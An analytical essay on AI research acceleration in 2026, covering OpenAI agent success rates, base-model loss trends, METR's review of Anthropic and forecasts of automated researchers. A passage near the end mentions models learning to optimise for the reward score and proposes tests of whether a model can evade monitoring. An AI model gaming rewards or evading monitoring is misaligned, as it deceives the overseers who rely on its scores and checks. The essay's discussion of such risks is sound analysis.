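OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November 2026, gives the most detailed figures on everyday work. Between March and October, the share of tasks that OpenAI's coding agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work that would take four to eight hours. Success varied widely by kind of work.

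| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

iXBT gives the figures for technical questions and environments, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) those for communication, analysis and infrastructure. The low rate for environments suggests that agents cannot yet take over this costly part of reinforcement learning.

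OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so part of the improvement could come from an easier mix of tasks. If staff trusted newer agents with harder work, the improvement could instead be understated. More computing time per task may also explain some of the higher success rate. Between May and October, the agents' daily running time per researcher grew from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once. At list prices, the median researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day in October, up from $1,500 in September, and the heaviest tenth of users spent at least $23,000 a day.

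In a survey of 101 staff, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep these agents for three months. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that in another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model.

People still supplied most of the ideas. For GPT-6 Astra, the pretraining researchers credited every central idea to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and one said that his idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Post-training and safety researchers credited people with all the main ideas for both models. Researchers complained that agents lack judgement about what is worth trying and produce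 low-quality work that needs close review. Documented human working weeks on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September.

These success rates rose more slowly than the benchmark scores. Percentage scores flatten near 0% and 100%, so it is fairer to compare the odds of success, meaning successes per failure. In the ECI formula, the logarithm of these odds rises steadily with capability.

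| Measure | Start | End | Months | Time for the odds to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 5% | 97.6% | 14 | 1.5 months |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% | 41.3% | 12½ | 2.6 months |
| OpenAI tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 7 | 3.8 months |
| OpenAI tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 7 | 4.6 months |

Scores rose fastest in mathematics, as expected if models improve faster on tasks whose answers are easier to check. But scores on freelance work, which people had to judge, rose faster than scores on an AI laboratory's tasks, even though many of those tasks involve code. The comparison is rough because the same gain in capability can raise one benchmark's score more than another's. Also, the first two rows record the best model at each date, while OpenAI's figures average over the agents its staff used.

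### Naam's minutes against the benchmark's hours

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses such company data to argue that benchmark curves greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upward for vague or impossible requests and faulty tools. Extrapolating METR's time horizons from ECI scores gives roughly six and nine hours, which are 41 and 33 times as long. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicts.

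METR's benchmark and OpenAI's company records define tasks, human times and success differently. METR's tasks are self-contained, while OpenAI's are whatever researchers gave an agent. Lee points out that workplace tasks often depend on other people and have goals that change. This difference between the tasks is part of Naam's point, since he wants to know how AI performs in messy conditions.

The difference in how human times were estimated is a bigger problem for Naam's comparison. METR's times mostly come from skilled people who were new to the task, while OpenAI's September analysis used an automated classifier to estimate how long a person would take. If those estimates assume someone who already knows the company's code, the same task counts as much shorter. Naam allows for a difference of up to tenfold between newcomers and specialists. A tenfold difference would cut his gaps of 33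 and 41 to factors of about three and four, which is less than a year of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. Since tenfold is the upper limit, the remaining gap is probably larger.

METR and OpenAI also define success differently. METR counts a task as successful if the result passes a program's checks. OpenAI used a classifier to infer outcomes from session records, and its September analysis excluded uncertain cases. The November figures count only tasks that agents completed without help. This restriction matters because people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September data.

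Code that passes tests can also fall short of what an employer needs. In METR (2025), code that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote for real software projects passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR concluded that such scores overestimate ability, because code can pass and still lack documentation or be too brittle to accept.

Naam's choice of an 80% success rate makes the gap especially sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. On METR's tests, GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, and its 50% horizon was 5.5 times as long. If 15% of a company's tasks fail because the request was impossible or a tool was broken, an agent must succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On a curve as steep as GPT-5's, this shortens the 80% horizon by another factor of 5.5, to under five minutes, even though the model is just as capable. If 20% of tasks failed for such reasons, the agent would have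 to succeed on all the rest. Naam's adjustment addresses this problem, but its correct size is hard to know.

The same sensitivity affects his claim about growth. A logistic curve through OpenAI's two published ranges, placing each at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, gives these approximate horizons:

| Horizon | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 133 minutes |
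| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

At an 80% success rate the horizon barely changed, as Naam says, but at 50% it doubled about every five months, close to the pace of METR's benchmark. The 50% values are more reliable, because October's lies within the range of OpenAI's data while both 80% values lie far below it. Agents probably became able to do much longer tasks but still often failed at short ones. This is a problem for an employer who wants to leave them unattended, but it is only weak evidence that their underlying ability is growing slowly.

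Other writers have mostly used Naam's argument without testing it. Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, cites his chart against a critic who had inferred short timelines from METR's horizons, the ECI and another research benchmark. Zvi replies indirectly in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stressing METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic have recently advanced about twice as fast as before. Naam's finding and METR's can both be true, since agents that often fail can still save researchers time when a failed attempt does little harm.

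Epoch AI (2026) found a little evidence of such savings in public code. It studied 41 core contributors to OpenAI's Codex project and had language models estimate how long each accepted change would have taken without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of contributor-days contained changes estimated to need more than 24 hours in total without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats this as an upper limit on time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built differently.

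### Checkability and its rivals

Like Wei, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in The Decoder, attributes the jagged pattern to verifiability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI risk, goes further and expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for anything one can definitely test, including AI research.

Models do not always do best on the tasks that are easiest to check. Readings of an analogue clock are very easy to check, and a program could draw millions of labelled clocks for training, yet the best model in Stanford's survey read them correctly only 50.1% of the time, against 90.1% for people. At OpenAI, agents did much better at communication than at writing inference code, although tests can check code. On freelance projects, agents often fail at programming but do well at designing logos.

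The NanoGPT speedrun is a still harder case for the claim because it is AI research with an exact measure of success. Volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and by spring 2026 they had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real speed-ups of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models turned out to be random variation between runs. METR estimated that people spend roughly $2,500 on each 1% improvement, mostly on ideas that fail. Newer models may do better, but an exact measure of success was not enough to make further improvement easy.

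The rival explanations also fail to cover every case. Pretraining text contains far more prose than research mathematics, yet users complain about the prose, so the amount of human data wrongly predicts that writing would be ahead. Task length predicts success within software, and OpenAI's agents did worse on longer tasks. But on the Remote Labor Index, the time a project takes a person does not predict how hard it is for an AI.

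Developers' priorities explain models' poor clock-reading best, because few customers pay for that skill. These priorities are hard to separate from how easily results can be checked, since a lab has good reason to invest where it can measure success. They also don't explain models' weak performance on inference code, which OpenAI needs every day.

Missing context fits the laboratory figures better. A mathematical problem is complete as stated, and a freelance project comes with its brief and files, but code that serves models to millions of users depends on a company's hardware, existing software and unwritten habits. This could explain why Fable 5.2 completed 41% of freelance projects with a median length of 11.5 hours, while OpenAI's agents completed only 35% of tasks lasting four to eight hours. The models, budgets and standards differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. Missing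 context does not explain the failures on building plans and 3D houses, where the agent has the files but must keep many parts consistent.

A stronger base model is another possible cause of the mathematical results. OpenAI had given its models open problems for more than a year, and according to The Free Press Journal, the breakthroughs began after an upgrade to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. If the verifier alone had been enough, the breakthroughs should have come earlier. OpenAI has not shown that post-training stayed the same across that upgrade, so the improvement could have come from the base model or post-training.

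How easily answers can be checked therefore explains the speed and certainty of progress in mathematics better than it explains which other kinds of work have progressed most. Easy checking probably increases gains when the base model already succeeds occasionally and the task includes all the information the model needs. The freelance results show that large gains are also possible when only people can judge the work, though the latest jump comes mainly from a single model.

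## What the laboratories have disclosed about their own progress

OpenAI's mathematical breakthroughs began after the company changed its base model, but outsiders could not tell how much better the new model was. In November 2026, OpenAI published figures on the new model. Earlier that month, METR reported its findings from Anthropic's internal records. Both disclosures point to faster progress over the past year, though they use different measures and cover little work that is hard to check.

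### OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5

On 22 November, Pachocki published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models on one fixed set of text. OpenAI reports about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, adds the values for GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the first reasoning models. thezvi describes GPT-5.2 as little different from GPT-4 and quotes Microsoft's estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol is near 0.82.

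| Model | Release | Log-perplexity of its base model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Close to GPT-4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Mid-2026 | About 0.82 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Late 2026 | 0.76 |
| Internal model | Unreleased | 0.73 |

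Two days later, METR published an analysis of the series, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). It fits two straight lines that meet in February 2026, leaving out the unreleased model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. The drop from 0.90 to 0.76 takes eleven months at the later pace and would have taken more than six years at the earlier one.

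The earlier figure of 0.022 a year averages over two different periods. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.08 in at most 15 months between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but by only about 0.01 in the 25 months between GPT-4 and o3. OpenAI's base models therefore improved quickly up to GPT-4, then more slowly than the average suggests.

The improvement resumed with GPT-5.3 in early 2026, according to thezvi, but GPT-5.5 still scored about the same as GPT-4.5. The first part of the fall therefore only brought OpenAI's regular models to the level that GPT-4.5, a very expensive model, had reached at least a year earlier. GPT-5.6 Sol and its successors then improved on that level.

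### What carried the gains in the flat years

The clearest evidence on this comes from a competitor, Anthropic. Jared Kaplan, its co-founder and chief science officer, answered Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time, and compared loss with the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. IT之家 reports the values for four OpenAI models.

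| Model | Log-perplexity | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. At the public index's pace since late 2024, a 22-point rise takes about a year and a half. Anthropic's own models showed the same pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.6 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

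Pretraining did plateau on this measure, and post-training produced the gains during the plateau. Those gains may have been concentrated in tasks with checkable answers, because post-training in that period relied heavily on reinforcement learning with verifiers. The AECI can't show whether they were, because it is built from benchmarks, which also favour tasks with clear answers.

The flat stretch is weaker evidence that pretraining had stopped working. GPT-4o and o1 have the same log-perplexity, probably because OpenAI built both on the same base model, so several of the flat points may come from the same training run. GPT-4.5 was a larger run, and it lowered the loss and scored ten points above GPT-4o on the AECI.

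Pachocki has proposed that laboratories agree on common limits based partly on loss. Kaplan argues against this by comparing GPT-4.5 with o3. A loss limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

### Whether the fall in 2026 is real

Toby Ord's suspicion that the shape of the curve is an artefact deserves a closer look, because there are several ways it could arise.

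One is the change of tokenizer from cl100k, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used, to the larger o200k, which OpenAI adopted with GPT-4o. A larger tokenizer usually splits the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. thezvi mentions a concern that the published series may not correct for this.

Suppose the new tokenizer needs 5% fewer tokens for the same code. A model as good as GPT-4 would then have a log-perplexity of 0.91/0.95, or about 0.96, on the new tokens. GPT-4o's value of 0.904 would be a real improvement of about 0.05, almost none of which shows on the chart, so the plateau would be partly due to the change of tokenizer. But the switch happened in 2024, so if OpenAI kept the same tokenizer afterwards, it can't have caused the drop in 2026.

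Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggests that laboratories report bits per byte instead:

$$\text{bits per byte}=\frac{\text{log-perplexity}}{\ln 2}\times\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{\text{number of bytes}}$$

If the old tokens average four bytes each, both versions of GPT-4 in the example score 0.33 bits per byte, so longer tokens no longer make the model look worse.

OpenAI also admits that the held-out set is small. Its size alone is unlikely to cause a sudden bend, because every model is tested on the same text and an unusually hard file raises the loss of all of them. The more serious problem is that the text is OpenAI's own code. The loss could fall without any improvement on other text if OpenAI put more code into its pretraining data. It could also fall if that data came to include text resembling the test, such as newer versions of the same files.

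With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft ran its own base model, MAI-2 Base, on the same held-out text with the same tokenizer and reported 0.819, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's score. Microsoft presumably trained on far less of OpenAI's private code, so familiarity with that code is unlikely to explain most of the fall. Both companies may still have shifted their training data towards code in general.

The improvement since February is therefore probably real for code. We don't know whether it extends to other text, which matters more to anyone expecting a broad jump in capability. A series of bits-per-byte measurements on a varied sample of prose would largely answer that question.

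### Why the loss fell

OpenAI attributes the steep fall mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power. According to the Free Press Journal, the company also says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, fills in the human side of this story. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw calls it common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for the two years before that. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems with large runs, applied two years of ordinary improvements together and then used computing power that had built up in the meantime. gw estimates five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2. The largest training runs take three to four months by outside estimates, so there was time for one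 or two overlapping steps up in scale.

gw thinks this is the null hypothesis, which any claim about AI speeding up pretraining has to beat, and faults METR's analysis for not including it. The numbers are at least compatible with it. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, log-perplexity fell by at least 0.06 a year. If it had gone on falling at that pace from March 2023, it would have reached about 0.69 by late 2026. The actual value for GPT-6.2 Astra is 0.76, and even the internal model is only at 0.73. The recent fall has not yet brought OpenAI back to its original course.

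Two models are very weak evidence of a trend, and each further reduction should be harder as the loss nears its floor. But the calculation does show that the 2026 pace can be explained without a new cause, because a developer that makes no progress for almost three years and then catches up will improve quickly for a while.

If a backlog of old ideas and unused computing power caused much of the fall in loss, the fall should soon slow as that backlog runs out. If automated research caused much of it, the pace could hold or increase. OpenAI's statement is consistent with both explanations, and the data so far cover less than a year after the break.

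### From lower loss to new abilities

Pachocki supports the measure by arguing that new abilities appeared as loss fell. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 could use step-by-step reasoning productively, which led OpenAI to train for it. The results in cybersecurity and mathematics came after loss fell below 0.8.

He drew up this list afterwards, and says nobody could tell in advance which abilities would arrive at which value. He expects more abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. At METR's fitted pace, a developer would get from 0.73 to that range in two to four months. Yudkowsky, whom thezvi quotes, likewise says that nobody on Earth predicted where on the axis any ability would fall.

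thezvi also questions whether lower loss caused the mathematical results, since nearly everything about these models improves over time and so nearly everything correlates. The flat years support his doubt. o1 and o3 became much better at mathematics with almost no change in loss.

The two published series together give a further reason for caution, because a sevenfold faster fall in loss has not produced a similarly clear change in measured ability. OpenAI's internal version of the capability index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, iXBT reported, compared with 14 on Epoch AI's public index. GPT-4.5 gained ten AECI points over GPT-4o with a fall of 0.028 in loss. At that rate, the fall from 0.90 to 0.76 would imply a gain of about 50 points, but the actual gain was far smaller.

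The comparison is crude because its conversion rate comes from one pair of models, and about half of the period since August 2025 falls before the break in February. Post-training may also need months to make use of a better base model. Still, the sevenfold figure applies to loss on code and doesn't establish a sevenfold speed-up in anything else.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's report of 5 November covers finished models, so it includes the effects of both pretraining and post-training. METR analyzed OpenAI's loss series using published numbers, but it had much more information at Anthropic.

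The investigation took about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). According to METR's summary, reproduced by thezvi, Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and the amounts its agents spent on them. It also provided records of efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute by domain, headcount, code output, spending on agents and staff surveys. METR interviewed about 15 key employees and worked closely with the two researchers it considered best informed about the subject. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

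METR found that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) takes the newer trend as 29 points a year, which implies about 15 before. Applying the confidence interval to that earlier rate gives a range of roughly 23 to 43 points a year for the newer trend. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's simpler summary that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before.

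METR's overall judgement is less precise than the statistical result. METR estimates that the pace is around twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times. NDTV also mentions disagreement within the team. Some well-informed people had expected a lower result. thezvi recalls that METR's researchers had not anticipated a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the document it published with Claude Opus 5.5 six weeks earlier.

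Anthropic's gain of 29 points a year is about twice the public frontier's 14. One reason is that METR counted unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, code-named Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic may also have been catching up, since a company that starts behind the best models can improve faster than the frontier until it reaches them. METR's figure covers only one company, so the whole industry may not have doubled its pace.

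### A steeper line or a single jump

The scores of Models 2 to 4 continue to climb steeply after Anthropic's leap with Mythos, its larger and more capable family of models. Adding the latest internal results raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. With public models alone, one could still argue that Anthropic made only that one leap and otherwise improved at the old rate. thezvi was sceptical of that reading but considers it valid until the internal models are added.

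dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a mixture also fits well: a substantial jump with Mythos, then a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. That would mean about 25 points a year from now on, compared with 29 on METR's line and 15 on the old trend. So the choice between the two makes a modest difference to the expected pace, and both lines are well above the old one.

A jump in capability that coincides with a larger family of models suggests that model size caused part of the gain, whereas a trend that steepens steadily fits better with AI assistance that keeps improving. METR says that causes other than AI assistance probably played a large role in the acceleration of late 2025, which leaves room for an effect of model size.

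dprkay also suspects that two of the internal results are not separate advances. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 share their dates with public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points differently, which suggests the same pretrained model at another stage of training. If so, the line after October 2025 rests on fewer independent models than the chart shows.

### Well-specified tasks

METR's conclusion applies to "well-specified tasks", and METR warns that it may be overstating the acceleration if only those tasks sped up. This is the finding's most important limitation as evidence of a broad jump in capabilities. Benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and a way to score the result, which developers also need for reinforcement learning. A laboratory that became twice as fast at building training environments could double the rate at which its models' index scores rise, without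 the models improving at anything it had no environment for.

The result fits a narrow acceleration at least as well as a broad one. Anthropic used reinforcement learning heavily throughout, and the result shows that the narrow part, the benchmark gains this training can produce, had not levelled off by October.

### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR believes that Anthropic's use of AI for research accounts for most of the present acceleration. It reached this conclusion partly by elimination, because it is confident that training compute did not grow faster than before. Kaplan's later figures support this. Most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations in training, and many used much less. That limit is about five times the estimate for GPT-4, a model from early 2023.

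The Indian Express reports that, in informal polls, employees with access to the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double the estimate staff had given a few months earlier with Mythos 5.

Such answers are hard to interpret, as METR says in the report. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report. It objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and the framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers. The informal October polls share some of these weaknesses.

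A twelvefold gain for individuals is compatible with a doubling for the company if AI speeds up only part of the work. Let $s$ be the share of the work, measured by the time it used to take, that AI makes 12 times as fast. The whole process then speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-s)+s/12}$$

which equals 2 when $s$ is about 55%. The other 45%, such as waiting for experiments to finish, takes as long as before. With help that was only six times as fast, the same calculation gives 1.83. So a doubling of what staff report would have added about 9% to the pace of the company. Even infinitely fast help with that 55% would bring only a speed-up of 2.2.

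The real process is more flexible. AI can take over more kinds of work, which raises $s$, and people can redesign their research to need less waiting. But unless $s$ rises, better assistants bring smaller and smaller gains. The employees told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and is not yet making very significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. They also described "signs of life" that this could change. If agents begin to do those parts, $s$ will rise, and so will the limit.

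Growing inputs are the main rival explanation. Capabilities also depend on the number of researchers, the computing power for experiments, and the money spent on data and training environments. If all of these grow at a constant percentage rate, an index such as the AECI may rise along a straight line. For the index to rise faster than that, at least one input has to grow faster or research has to become more productive. METR's finding rules out faster growth in training compute, but does not by itself rule out faster growth in staff, experiments or purchased data.

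METR had data on several of these, and its full analysis estimated the contributions of compute, data and algorithmic progress. Outsiders cannot check the result because redactions limited how much of its detailed estimates METR could publish. The distinction is also blurry, because an agent that writes code or runs an experiment costs money and uses chips, which makes AI assistance itself a rapidly growing input. OpenAI's researchers used much more of it in October than in September. Agents could speed up a company's research in the same way as hiring, and the gain would last only as long as the company could keep paying for more of them.

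This makes "a majority due to AI" a plausible judgement by people who have seen the evidence, but readers can't reconstruct it from the public version. OpenAI's claim that automation contributed only partly to its fall in loss doesn't contradict this judgement, because it concerns pretraining at another company. Coding agents may also help more with the many environments and experiments that reinforcement learning needs than with pretraining, but neither company has published a comparison that would show this.

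### Bottlenecks and redactions

METR looked for anything that would stop the acceleration within 12 months and saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithmic progress, compute for training or experiments, or data. If Anthropic were about to run out of human text and had no adequate substitute, METR's researchers would have had a good chance of seeing it in the records on data efficiency and pretraining. Their finding is consistent with Villalobos and colleagues' median date of 2028 for using up the stock of text, and it suggests that synthetic data and training environments are at least keeping pace for now.

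The finding is weak, however. METR says its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and that it is not confident in its current view. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so nobody else can tell how close any of the limits are. Twelve months is also a short horizon for an industry that plans data centres years ahead.

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, along with the detailed description of the data METR had seen. The agreement allowed METR to state how much access it had, that there were redactions, and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material, which they do. METR takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. It also criticised Anthropic, writing that the company's public risk report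 of August understated the acceleration. METR's judgement therefore deserves considerable weight, but readers still have to take it on trust.

According to ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, writing that details of what is driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the research. He also promised a report within weeks with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace and its position under its safety policy. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed that policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration."

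Kaplan's post of 4 December weighs loss as a basis for limits, and also adds one of the series that outsiders had been asking for. He worries that a limit on loss alone would be easy to game and would push developers towards still more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to optimise for the score. He would rather combine capability scores taken after post-training with direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, records of how much AI is speeding up research, and auditors inside the companies.

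## What forecasters expect, and how earlier forecasts fared

METR's report on Anthropic led several forecasters to bring their dates forward, some by years. On 10 November, five days after the report's release, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, predicted that AI would probably be able to replace human AI researchers during 2027. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Eli Lifland, a member of the group, had previously expected this in about 2030. Others still expect progress to slow from 2027.

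### Automated researchers in 2027

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will arrive. An AI company has a SAR when it would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Everyone on the team expects this in 2027. The definition omits a third option, people working with AI, which is how laboratories operate now and could still beat the other two. A company could therefore reach the milestone and still have good reason to keep its researchers.

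The team also forecasts Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which would outperform the best human experts at virtually every task and could automate all white-collar work. Its members put the chance of TED-AI arriving before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. SAR covers only one profession, but it is expected to lead to TED-AI by automating research. As thezvi explains, a company with an SAR could use it to build better AI, so the broader system would soon follow. On this view, skill at mathematics need not carry over to advice on mergers, because automated researchers would find methods that work for both. If their discoveries helped mainly with tasks a program can score, SAR could arrive on time without the jump to TED-AI.

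METR had guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. If the company now works at 1.9 times its earlier pace, 80% of the increase amounts to a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even in the team's most aggressive model-based forecast, the chance of such a speed-up by November was below 4%. Lifland and colleagues then estimated a date for SAR in several ways.

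| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| The team's existing model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| A straight line through AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| The growing research speed-up per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's records of how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
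| The productivity gains that employees report | Mid-2028 |

Several of these methods extend a recent trend without allowing for further acceleration from automation, so they could underestimate the pace of progress. Most of the methods also depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent forecasts would be. Outsiders cannot check the most important data behind METR's estimate.

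In the median model run behind the February date, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026, but people at OpenAI still supplied most of the ideas. Anthropic's internal models may be better, but this evidence suggests that the runs start too high. The date moves later when the team also requires the runs to match a slower pace in May 2026.

Selecting runs that match a surprising measurement can also give that measurement too much weight. Suppose a fast pace had a 4% chance beforehand, and that METR's method would detect a fast pace 80% of the time when it was real and wrongly report one 10% of the time when it was not. A report of a fast pace would raise the chance from 4% to only 25%. If the starting chance were 20%, the same report would raise it to 67%. How much forecasters should revise their estimates therefore depends on how much they trusted the old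 model, and Lifland and colleagues have good reason to trust it less. They call their analysis of why it failed highly preliminary.

Other people who follow AI closely reached different conclusions from the same report. thezvi puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. Without a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, speaking in his personal capacity, says there is a reasonable chance of a mass-casualty disaster or the overthrow of a government within six months. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the fear that a government will be overthrown by May as an outlier. It reports a consensus, even among the people most worried about AI, that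 such extreme risks are more likely a few years away.

### Pachocki's analogy with mathematics

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects that a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining could begin as soon as 2027. According to The Free Press Journal, he bases this forecast on OpenAI's breakthroughs in mathematics, where answers to long-standing questions began to appear one after another in a single Slack thread after the company upgraded its base model. He thinks deep learning research could go the same way, because people in that field have often overlooked simple ideas for years.

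If he is right, the gains could be broad, because they would come from better base models. The analogy is strongest for ideas that researchers can test on a small model, and weaker for ideas that work only at large scale, where no test is as quick as a proof checker. Even in METR's NanoGPT test, which used a small model, the AI entries produced only slight speed-ups.

Those entries came from models older than the ones Pachocki has in mind, and progress in mathematics also looked slow until the upgrade. But his forecast is hard to score, because "avalanche" doesn't specify how many advances and "as soon as 2027" gives only an earliest date.

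### Why progress might slow from 2027

One argument for a slowdown is that reinforcement learning provides only a temporary boost, because developers can make the cheap early increases only once. After that, METR's time horizon should grow at its older pace again. A commentator who made this argument after METR's January 2026 revision expected growth to start slowing in 2026 and to be back at the older pace in 2027.

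The boost would still leave a lasting gain. If the horizon started at one hour and doubled every 3.5 months for two years, then every seven months, it would remain longer than if it had doubled every seven months throughout.

| Years after the start | Always every 7 months | Fast for two years, then slow | Always every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 2 | 11 hours | 116 hours | 116 hours |
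| 3 | 35 hours | 380 hours | 1,250 hours |

Models' horizons would grow more slowly but still more than triple every year, and the models would stay about two years ahead of the old trend.

The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when the reported doubling time was about 3.6 months, but under the forecast it could still come at any point in 2027. The same commentator thought AI would probably need a horizon of around six months to double the speed of research at AI companies, and that models might reach that horizon in early 2028. METR estimated that Anthropic was already close to that speed-up when the best models could reportedly finish tasks that take a person about a week. If METR is right, AI became useful to researchers at a much shorter horizon than expected, and its help could offset some of the lost growth in reinforcement learning.

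Toby Ord also expects appreciable slowing, but from 2027 rather than in 2026, partly because reinforcement learning and longer reasoning are becoming more expensive. He also argues that reinforcement learning improves only those abilities that have verifiable rewards and matter enough to the industry for it to train them heavily. He thinks benchmark gains since the first reasoning models have therefore been a poorer guide to AI's other abilities than earlier gains were. He allows that new computing power and better engineering could make the timing of the slowdown less clear. Scores on a benchmark that ignores cost could also keep rising while each improvement becomes more expensive, so a fair test of his forecast would have to compare models at the same cost per task.

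Cost could later limit the growth of the largest training systems. If they keep growing at the recent rate, they will cost trillions of dollars soon after 2030, more than AI companies could pay unless their revenue grew enormously. People who find this convincing often give two-peaked forecasts, in which transformative AI most likely arrives either during the present build-out of computing power or much later.

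Dwarkesh made a different case in December 2025, when he called himself moderately bearish about the short term and "explosively bullish" about the long term. He argued that if models will soon learn on the job as people do, it is pointless for laboratories to buy environments that teach models one skill at a time. If models won't soon learn this way, he argued, AI that can replace workers in general is not close.

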